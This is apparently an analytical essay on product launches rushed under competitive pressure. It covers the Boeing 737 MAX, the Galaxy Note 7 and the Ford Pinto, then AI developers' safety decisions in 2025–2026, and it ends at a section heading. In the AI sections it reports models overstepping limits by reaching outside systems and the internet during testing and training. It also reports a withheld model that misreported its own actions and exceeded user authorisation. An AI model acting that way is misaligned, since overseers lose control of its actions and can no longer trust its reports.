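Boeing's wish to sell the MAX as needing no simulator training explains its later conduct better than schedule pressure does. In June 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2017 Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, wrote that pilots moving to the MAX would not have to train in a simulator, and said of any such requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." Airlines choosing between the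 MAX and the A320neo would consider the cost of training, so competition with Airbus made this selling point more valuable.

Another year of development would not have removed Boeing's incentive to keep MCAS inconspicuous. The company could also have made the system safer, since after the crashes it redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and not to activate repeatedly. Rivalry probably influenced what Boeing built and how little it told pilots, but Boeing is a poor example of a company that ran out of time.

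Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably have designed a new aircraft later in the decade that did not need MCAS. That aircraft would not necessarily have been safer. Regulators grounded Boeing's previous all-new airliner, the 787, in 2013 after its batteries overheated.

The FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash was a more direct cause of the second crash than anything Boeing decided in 2011. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a repair the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. Flights continued while Boeing worked on new software, and Flight 302 crashed three months after the estimate.

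### Samsung's burning phones

Samsung released the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016, a few weeks before Apple's iPhone 7. Some of the phones caught fire, and within two weeks Samsung announced a recall of 2.5 million. Some of the replacements also caught fire, and Samsung discontinued the phone in October.

That September, Bloomberg cited unnamed people who said Samsung's managers had heard the next iPhone would have few new features. The managers saw an opportunity, the sources said, so they brought the launch forward and pressed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines. Samsung published its explanation in January 2017, after testing about 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. It blamed different defects in batteries from two suppliers. One battery had too little room at a corner, which could bend the electrodes until they touched. The other had badly finished welds that could pierce the insulation.

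Both accounts could be true. A bent electrode explains why a phone burned, and a hurried schedule might explain why nobody had noticed the bend. But Samsung had reason to prefer a purely technical explanation, and Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, so the link to Apple is plausible but unproven. Samsung afterwards introduced an eight-point battery check that included X-rays. If these checks had not been part of its normal process, Samsung did not skip them to beat the iPhone. The replacement phones may be a better example of haste, but Samsung needed those within weeks because its customers were carrying dangerous phones.

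### How the Ford Pinto became a legend

The usual story of the Ford Pinto is that Ford rushed out a small car to compete with imports, discovered that its fuel tank could explode, and calculated that paying for the deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz compared that account with the trial record and the accident statistics.

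Ford prepared its cost-benefit calculation for federal regulators, who were considering a rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. It was not about the fires after rear-end collisions that made the Pinto notorious, as people think. It covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks across the industry. At $11 per vehicle, meeting the rule would have cost $137 million, compared with an estimated benefit of $49.5 million. Ford took its value of $200,000 per life from the regulators. The jury in the best-known Pinto trial never saw the document.

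Some accounts also exaggerated the number of deaths. A 1977 article in Mother Jones magazine estimated at least 500 deaths from burns, but regulators could attribute only 27 to fires after rear-end collisions. Schwartz found that the Pinto's overall death rate was about average for a small car of its time, although its record on rear-end fires was worse. Many other American cars also had the fuel tank behind the rear axle, so Ford's short schedule does not explain the tank's position very well.

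None of this makes Ford blameless. A California appeals court found in 1981 that the company had known of inexpensive changes that would have made the tank safer and had sold the car without them. This is a serious charge, but it is about cost. The Pinto is a weak example of a rushed launch because the claim that Ford rushed it is the part of the story with the least evidence.

People still invoke the legend of the Ford Pinto. On September 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had ignored employees' warnings about how it monitored models during testing. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, saw "shades of the Ford Pinto scandal". He predicted that the story would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit and that punitive damages would be high.

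Warnings sent before the harm would be better evidence than Ford's calculation, provided they were about the danger that caused it. The Pinto is a less certain guide to the damages, because the jury in the best-known case awarded $125 million in punitive damages and the judge reduced them to $3.5 million.

### What a collection of failures leaves out

Even if critics described every famous case accurately, the cases together could not show how dangerous rushing is. Suppose firms launch 1,000 products and rush 300 of them, and that 5% of the rushed products fail, compared with 3% of the other 700.

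| | Launches | Failures | Launches that did not fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rushed** | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| **Not rushed** | 700 | 21 | 679 |

A casebook about the 15 rushed failures leaves out the 21 failures that had nothing to do with rushing and the 285 rushed launches that did not fail. A reader could easily conclude that rushing usually ends in disaster, although 95% of the rushed launches avoided it.

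Rushing still does harm in this example, since it raises the failure rate by two-thirds. But if the rushed products were otherwise like the rest, 3% of them, or 9, would have failed anyway, so the rush caused only 6 of the 15 failures. An investigator who picked one of the 15 at random would have a 40% chance of finding a failure that more time would have prevented, even if many emails showed pressure to meet a deadline.

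The casebook could not show whether rushing made launches more likely to fail. If 300 rushed launches failed at the same 3% rate as the others, there would be 9 cases to write about. If only 2% failed, there would still be 6, even though rushed launches failed less often than the others.

Collecting all 36 failures would help. If firms rushed 42% of these products but only 30% of all products, that would suggest that rushing was risky. But nobody knows the share for all products, because nobody keeps a list of successful products for which a firm skipped a test. Investigators also look harder for signs of haste after a disaster. Few people outside Boeing would have heard of the countdown clock if the 737 MAX had flown safely for 20 years.

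Thomas makes a similar point about the FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees to check Boeing's designs. The FAA had certified six other Boeing models under the same arrangement, including three versions of the 787, and none of them had had a fatal accident by 2020, when Thomas wrote. That is a fair reason to doubt that the arrangement alone caused the crashes, but six models are too few to rule out a weakness that leads to disaster only occasionally.

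A higher failure rate also matters more for some products than for others. In the example, a firm would have one extra failure for every 50 launches it rushed. A games company might accept that, but an aircraft maker shouldn't.

### Thousands of proteins

Researchers can avoid this problem if they have records of the successes as well as the failures. Hill and Stein used one such record, a public archive called the Protein Data Bank, and found that work on the most sought-after proteins was faster and poorer. They started with 128,876 structures and kept 20,434. Most of the structures they dropped came from papers that presented more than one, and most of the rest were not the first structure of their protein. The archive rates how well each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein did not have to rely on anyone's opinion of its quality.

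They could not observe how much competition each team expected. As a proxy, they predicted how often other researchers would cite each protein's structure, using facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

Teams working on the more promising proteins were 60% more likely to be in a race, a difference of 4 percentage points. Their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would make an average structure worse than about three-quarters of all structures.

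Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of each protein, in case promising proteins were harder to work on, but this made little difference to their results. They also ran a survey experiment in which they randomly told researchers from several fields that a project faced more or less competition. Those who believed that a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry can make people skip checks, although a survey can't reproduce the pressure of a real race.

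The harm was mostly financial. Later teams usually produced better structures of the same proteins, but they generally needed a whole new experiment, which typically cost $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. These laboratories hurried even though, unlike software companies, they could not repair their work cheaply.

### Players who fell behind

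In July 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment in which 338 people, recruited online, played a simulated AI race. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe move more often. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but unsafe moves increased the winner's risk of losing everything. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They had also expected players' general attitude to risk to predict their choices, and it did not.

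An unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round did predict an unsafe move. It raised the odds by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9 for a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe. If such a player had a 50% chance of playing unsafe after the opponent played safe, the chance would be about 65% after the opponent played unsafe.

The effect of falling behind was less certain. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third in one version of the analysis, which was barely statistically significant. In another version, the increase was about a quarter and was not statistically significant. Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to do it again. The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development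 in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, is therefore stronger than its results justify. The results better support the idea that players copy a rival's unsafe moves.

The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. Real developers can endanger other people, which might make them more or less careful than these players.

### Lenient garages and faster patches

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. They are supposed to follow strict rules, but a garage that fails a car may lose the driver's future tests and repair work to a competitor. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages and found that those with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars.

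The effect of competition was stronger for cars whose results were easiest to fake. Garages tested cars built before 1996 by measuring their exhaust, and a mechanic could cheat with a temporary adjustment or by testing a different car. From 2004 they tested newer models by connecting to the car's own computer. If the pattern arose only because neighbourhoods with many garages had cleaner cars, the ease of cheating should not have mattered.

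Economists who model races disagree about whether each extra rival makes matters worse. In the study, each additional competitor up to about the sixth made a garage more lenient, but by a diminishing amount. New garages were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by being lenient, presumably because they had few customers and needed to win some. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave were less likely to respond this way.

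Competition can also make firms take more care. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared how long software companies took to patch a flaw depending on how many other companies' products shared it. They found that competition made companies release patches sooner.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* found that companies in other markets also affected patching. One likely reason is that a patch from any company can reveal the flaw to attackers, which puts other companies' customers at risk. The result concerns repairs after release, so it is compatible with the view that competition makes software companies launch too early.

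Garages and software companies may respond differently to competition because their customers want different things. A driver benefits from a lenient emissions test, while other people breathe the fumes. A business can be harmed by security flaws in the software it uses, so it has a reason to prefer a supplier that fixes them quickly.

Airlines that bought the 737 MAX saved money if their pilots did not need simulator training, but they stood to lose aircraft and passengers in a crash. Boeing told them about the saving and left MCAS out of the manual. Lion Air considered simulator training for its MAX pilots in June 2017, sixteen months before its flight 610 crashed. In messages obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Forkner blamed the idea on the airline's "own stupidity" and said he was "scrambling" to find a way out of it. The training might not have saved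 the flight, because a simulator session that left out MCAS would not have prepared the pilots for what happened.

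## How AI developers have decided under pressure since 2025

Most of what outsiders know about AI developers' recent decisions comes from employees who talked to reporters and from the companies' own announcements, whereas investigators of the 737 MAX crashes could read Boeing's internal records. The employees' accounts and the announcements show that rivals influence how fast developers work and what their safety rules require, but they rarely show that pressure from a rival caused a particular fault. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also held back models or delayed training several times, often after something had gone wrong.

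### Days to test a new model

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangers. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

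OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that sources told the Financial Times the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

The sources also said that the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had trained further on a dangerous subject, such as biology, to see how much help a determined criminal could get from them. It had done so only for older, less capable models. Some testers also examined unfinished versions that OpenAI later changed, and a former technical employee called this bad practice.

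Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automated tests saved time and that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the ones it released. It also pointed out that no common standard required the extra training.

OpenAI clearly spent less time testing o3 than GPT-4. The missing biology tests are stronger evidence of a dropped check than the shorter testing time, because the company had promised to run them. Automated tests can finish overnight what would take a person weeks, although they mostly find dangers that somebody has already thought of. No one has traced a particular harm to o3's shorter testing.

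OpenAI had a technical reason to test faster as well as a competitive one. Four days after the newspaper's report, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could keep up. But a company with no competitors could have tested each model for months and released fewer of them.

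By July 2026 the complaint extended beyond OpenAI. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said that developers were giving them far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not name the developers. Outside testers often had to share one connection to a model, with a cap on usage, so they could not run large tests in the time they had.

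Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said testing periods were short because developers give testers access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," Chan said. Under that arrangement, a developer in no hurry could restrict its testers just as much. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may also keep quiet about how little time they get, so the problem could be worse than the public complaints suggest.

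Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, thinks release is no longer the most important time to test a model, because a dangerous model can do harm during training. If he is right, even a developer that tests for months before release could be starting too late.

### A warning about monitoring

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Some months later, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Google,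 Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that the company was committed to safety and took any concerns seriously. Pusateri said OpenAI kept improving its security but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some of its development.

The employees had warned of a closely related danger before the harm occurred. OpenAI has since confirmed part of their complaint, acknowledging in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Better monitoring might not have prevented the incident, but it would probably have alerted the company sooner.

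The executives put a release date ahead of a warning, but the emails do not show that they did so because of a rival. Their answer, as The New York Times describes it, does not explain why the date mattered. They may have been trying to beat Anthropic, or they may have wanted good news for investors before OpenAI sold shares to the public, for which it filed papers in June. Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, said OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure", but he does not work at OpenAI.

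Some of the newspaper's other findings suggest a weakness in management that went beyond launches. Independent researchers found flaws in OpenAI's office systems that would have let them read employees' messages, and said the company at first disregarded their reports. No model's release date depended on those systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who often criticises OpenAI, called the incidents "in some sense" a problem specific to the company, but added that its competitors were not much better. David Robinson also blamed the company's culture in his resignation essay.

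Incidents at four competing developers could mean that competition made all of them careless, but they could also mean that nobody yet knows how to contain such capable models reliably. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the two employees are anonymous, but reporters saw the messages themselves.

### OpenAI's "code red", Grok 4 and Meta's chatbots

In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, three years after Google declared one over ChatGPT. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier, and it outperformed OpenAI's models on many tests. Altman told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and to postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month, although The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that the model had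 been in development for months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week.

Gemini 3 clearly prompted OpenAI's code red, but it is much less clear that the company gave up any safety testing as a result. Employees who want time to improve a model may just want it to write better code. The code red also delayed some products, because the people who would have launched them were working on ChatGPT.

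xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the kind of safety report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually publish with a major model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called this irresponsible. They worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a report in August.

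xAI evidently did not let the report hold up the launch. But it had no settled habit of publishing such reports, so the omission may reflect a low standard rather than a rush. No internal document has emerged that links the date to a competitor.

"I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," Mark Zuckerberg said of Meta's chatbots, according to employees who spoke to The Wall Street Journal in 2025. The newspaper reported that he had pushed staff to make the chatbots more engaging and that Meta had loosened the limits on them. It also found in tests that the chatbots would hold sexual conversations with users registered as minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and unrepresentative, denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards, and said it had made such conversations harder to have.

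The remark is second-hand, but it fits his later testimony that Meta had been slow to see the threat from TikTok. It suggests that a past defeat can hurry a company as much as a current competitor. If Meta chose to loosen the limits, more testing would not have changed that decision, so the case looks more like a race to the bottom than a rushed launch.

### OpenAI's rule about less careful rivals

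A company's safety framework is more reliable evidence than a reported remark of how rivals affect the company, because the company approves the framework's wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to competitors in their frameworks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability could make it easier to cause severe harm in existing ways, and it needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways to cause severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development as well.

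Another developer might release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements, but only on these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

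The argument for the rule is that safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same help from another. If a criminal can already get instructions for an attack from a competitor's model, blocking those instructions in ChatGPT prevents few attacks. OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's to avoid a race to the bottom.

The conditions would slow such a race but might not stop it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a competitor releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 4. OpenAI could lower its own to 5. If another company then released one with safeguards of 2, OpenAI could go down to 3. Each reduction might add little risk, because the less careful company would already have created most of it, but over time OpenAI's safeguards would fall close to those of the least careful developer.

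A less noticeable passage in the framework also lets rivals' models affect ordinary decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The same three conditions do not apply to that judgement.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that from 2023 the company promised to pause development and deployment, regardless of what its competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

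Anthropic replaced this rule on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. The policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

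Anthropic also had reasons for changing its policy that had little to do with competitors. Its announcement explained that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold (Anthropic, 2026). By the time a long study was finished, more powerful models were available. There were also some safeguards that no company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes the highest level of protection against the theft of a model as "currently not possible". A developer without rivals would have had the same difficulties, but it could have responded by stopping, as the old policy required.

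An appendix makes some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | It will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | It will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
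| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to hurry is greatest. It argues that a pause would then do little good. Polborn's model supports this argument, because in that model the most reckless developer determines the danger for everyone. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that credibly commits to caution also slows its competitors, which is a reason to regret the change.

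The new promises resemble the two-firm example with a 25% danger, in which each firm would prefer to wait if it trusted the other to wait too. They work only if developers can see how careful the others are, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack this information. The July 2026 version of the policy still had the appendix.

The two companies' rules differ in when a rival can affect them. OpenAI may lower a safeguard only after another company has released a dangerous model. Anthropic gave up its promise in preparation for a situation that, by its own account, had "not yet arisen". OpenAI must also keep its safeguards above its competitor's level, whereas Anthropic now relies more on public goals and regular risk reports. Outsiders can use these to criticise the company, but a missed goal does not by itself stop a release.

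Both companies have therefore said in writing that they may change their safety standards in response to competitors. Few firms in the older cases said this in writing. Neither document shows that a company released a particular model sooner as a result.

### Two pauses in training at OpenAI

When OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026, the occasion and the cost varied.

| Decision | What came before it | Known cost |
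|---|---|---|
| **April:** Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview | Results of its own tests | Lost sales to other customers |
| **August:** OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | The July incident and test results | Delays to research and a large bill for monitoring |
| **September 20:** OpenAI pauses its most advanced training | A model gained internet access | 11 days |
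| **September 28:** OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in its own tests, after incidents with other models | A few weeks without a new top model |
| **November 30:** Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had Critical capability in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the July incident, so the decision is one of the better examples of a safety framework restraining a developer before the model had done any harm.

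Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training rewards its better attempts.) Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company gave both the July incident and the Astra results as reasons.

OpenAI said the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, so it added roughly $1 million to every $5 million spent on running them. A competitor that skipped the monitoring would save that money.

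However, the delay to Astra itself was short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within seven weeks of saying the model might have Critical capability. In 2025, the company had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it was still planning changes to cover such models.

OpenAI's September pause was a response to a failure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that the company suspended training after one of its advanced models gained internet access on September 20. Training restarted on October 1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, and OpenAI later announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access.

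Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted whether the safety gained by cutting models off from the internet was worth the burden for a company that did it alone. But OpenAI was not entirely alone, because, according to InfoCom, Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI may have copied its competitor's caution, as the idea of a race to the top predicts, but both companies had also had incidents that gave them the same reason to act.

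### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and use it in ChatGPT and its programming product, Codex, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). On September 28, the company said it would not release the model. In tests, it had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed what the user had authorised.

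In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra persisted with difficult tasks better than earlier models did. A more persistent model may also be more likely to ignore an instruction that would stop it from finishing a task.

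OpenAI's decision was almost the reverse of Google's with Bard. Internal tests showed that the model wasn't ready, and OpenAI withheld it even though a strong competitor was selling a better one. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the decision left Anthropic with a clear advantage among the most capable models. If OpenAI had cared only about keeping up, it would have had good reason to release the model.

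But Altman described the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. A customer who asks a model to update a database needs to know what it changed, so the decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that endangered only people who aren't its customers.

OpenAI acted before GPT-6.1 Astra had reached any customer. By then there had been two months of bad news about its other models, and another scandal could have been very expensive for a company preparing to sell shares. According to OpenAI, that month's training pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra.

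The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The cancelled model was due in October, so OpenAI lost weeks rather than months. It also kept the underlying model for further training, which preserved most of the work.

OpenAI lost little by cancelling the replacement for GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for less than a month, because it releases models often. A developer that releases a model every month or two can skip one and soon have another, whereas Boeing would have lost years if it had abandoned the 737 MAX. Such frequent releases also leave testers only days to examine each model.

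Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and thought it peculiar that anyone was debating whether to release the model. Fazl Barez wanted independent oversight because outsiders could not tell how OpenAI had decided. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide.

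### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, several months before the July incident, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. The company's tests had shown that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting such weaknesses. A general release would have offered criminals the same ability before anyone had repaired the software.

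Anthropic could have sold its most capable model to anyone, but it limited access to selected organisations and gave up other sales because of a danger mainly to other people. This is good evidence against the view that competition always forces an early launch. The company sacrificed less than it would have by withholding the model altogether, because the selected organisations could still become paying customers. The announcement was also useful advertising for the model's capabilities.

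A developer can also restrict a model more easily while no competitor sells anything similar. Customers who could not get Mythos Preview could not find a better model elsewhere. The decision to restrict it therefore shows how Anthropic acted when it had a lead, which is a situation in which its policy commits it to delay. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if it were a month behind.

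In a November essay, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. He also objects to its strategy of setting a good example while building ever more powerful models, because competitors may copy its speed as well as its safety measures.

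### Promises to slow down

Leaders of AI companies can sincerely want development to slow down while their staff still compete to be first. On September 12, 2026, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, each agreed that developers needed to slow down. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* also reports that just before this, OpenAI's researchers saw rumours online that Anthropic had solved a famous problem in mathematics. They set their own model to work on it and celebrated when they thought it had succeeded.

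Max Tegmark, who has campaigned against the race for years, saw the four as "well-meaning business leaders who are trapped in this race to the bottom". If he is right, each of them has a selfish reason to ask for a slowdown that binds the others, as in the two-firm example.

Some sceptics thought that OpenAI and Anthropic, which faced enormous computing bills, had financial reasons to postpone their share sales and were presenting these reasons as concern for safety. President Trump also suggested that there was more to the leaders' concerns, and wrote that Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel", as TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* reported. Others objected that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States.

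The statements were easy to make, so what the companies did afterwards is better evidence of what they meant. Altman and Amodei had promised outside evaluators early access to their companies' systems, and Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo would place six people inside the company for four months.

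Mowshowitz welcomes this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. The evaluators see only what their study requires. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators are still likely to learn more than the testers who had a few days with a finished model, because they can study models during training.

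Two days later OpenAI published its new review rules. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers. The company also prepares safety cases, which are arguments backed by evidence that a model is safe enough. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

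The new rules respond to what went wrong in July. An employee with the same worry about monitoring could now raise it in a formal review. But the company conducts the review itself, as Google did for Bard, and the rules won't be tested until a model that executives badly want to release fails its review.

Amodei announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic was delaying its next generation of models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes this as a pause in general releases. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports more specifically that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Mathur also reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed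 over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay, though Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own in July and September. The delay is the clearest case since the September statements of a developer choosing to wait when no new failure of its own had forced it to.

Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor and about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic can reduce the loss if its researchers use the time to improve their methods, but the people it moved to security can't do that while they are fixing software.

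Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reported that shares in Anthropic, which had only recently gone public, were up 8%. One day's price is poor evidence of what shareholders thought, though, and they may be less patient if OpenAI releases a much better model in the spring. Anthropic has said it may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

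## Where AI developers differ from the earlier firms

Someone who compares an AI developer with Boeing may conclude that a regulator should approve every model before release, while a comparison with an ordinary software company may suggest that the developer can sell its models first and fix them later. Each comparison is partly right, so anyone who picks one needs a reason for choosing it.

### How to use a precedent

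Early in 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier. Health officials remembered the pandemic of 1918 and recommended vaccinating the whole country. Russell Alexander, a public health professor advising them, asked what evidence, such as where or when further cases appeared, would persuade them to stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after some recipients developed a paralysing illness.

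Richard Neustadt and Ernest May discuss this episode in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book about how governments use and misuse history. They recommend that decision-makers first separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody proposes a historical parallel, they should list how it resembles the present case and how it differs. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, reports May's rule of thumb that people who can't name at least three similarities and three differences need to discuss the parallel further. NASA's outline of the method also recommends putting odds on the possible outcomes and asking, as Alexander did, what new evidence would change a presumption.

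The lists help only if people then ask which entries affect the conclusion. For example, a chatbot, unlike an aircraft, does not fly. That difference doesn't affect whether a manager would cut a test to meet a date, but it greatly affects how many people would die from a fault the test would have found. The older cases are therefore a better guide to how managers behave under pressure than to how much damage they do.

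Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law, collected 55 analogies for AI, from electricity to nuclear weapons, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. Maas points out that several analogies are always possible and that each favours different rules. An analogy can also mislead by leaving out an important trait or by suggesting one that AI doesn't have. Analogies may have only a modest effect on people's opinions. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher policing than those who read a description of it as a "virus", but most people in both groups favoured it.

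Maas recommends asking what each analogy for AI obscures, rather than looking for the one correct analogy. RAND similarly looked for differences as well as similarities when it compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. For launches under competitive pressure, the differences between AI developers and earlier firms that matter most concern recalls, testing, shared faults, victims and outside scrutiny.

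### Whether a developer can take a model back

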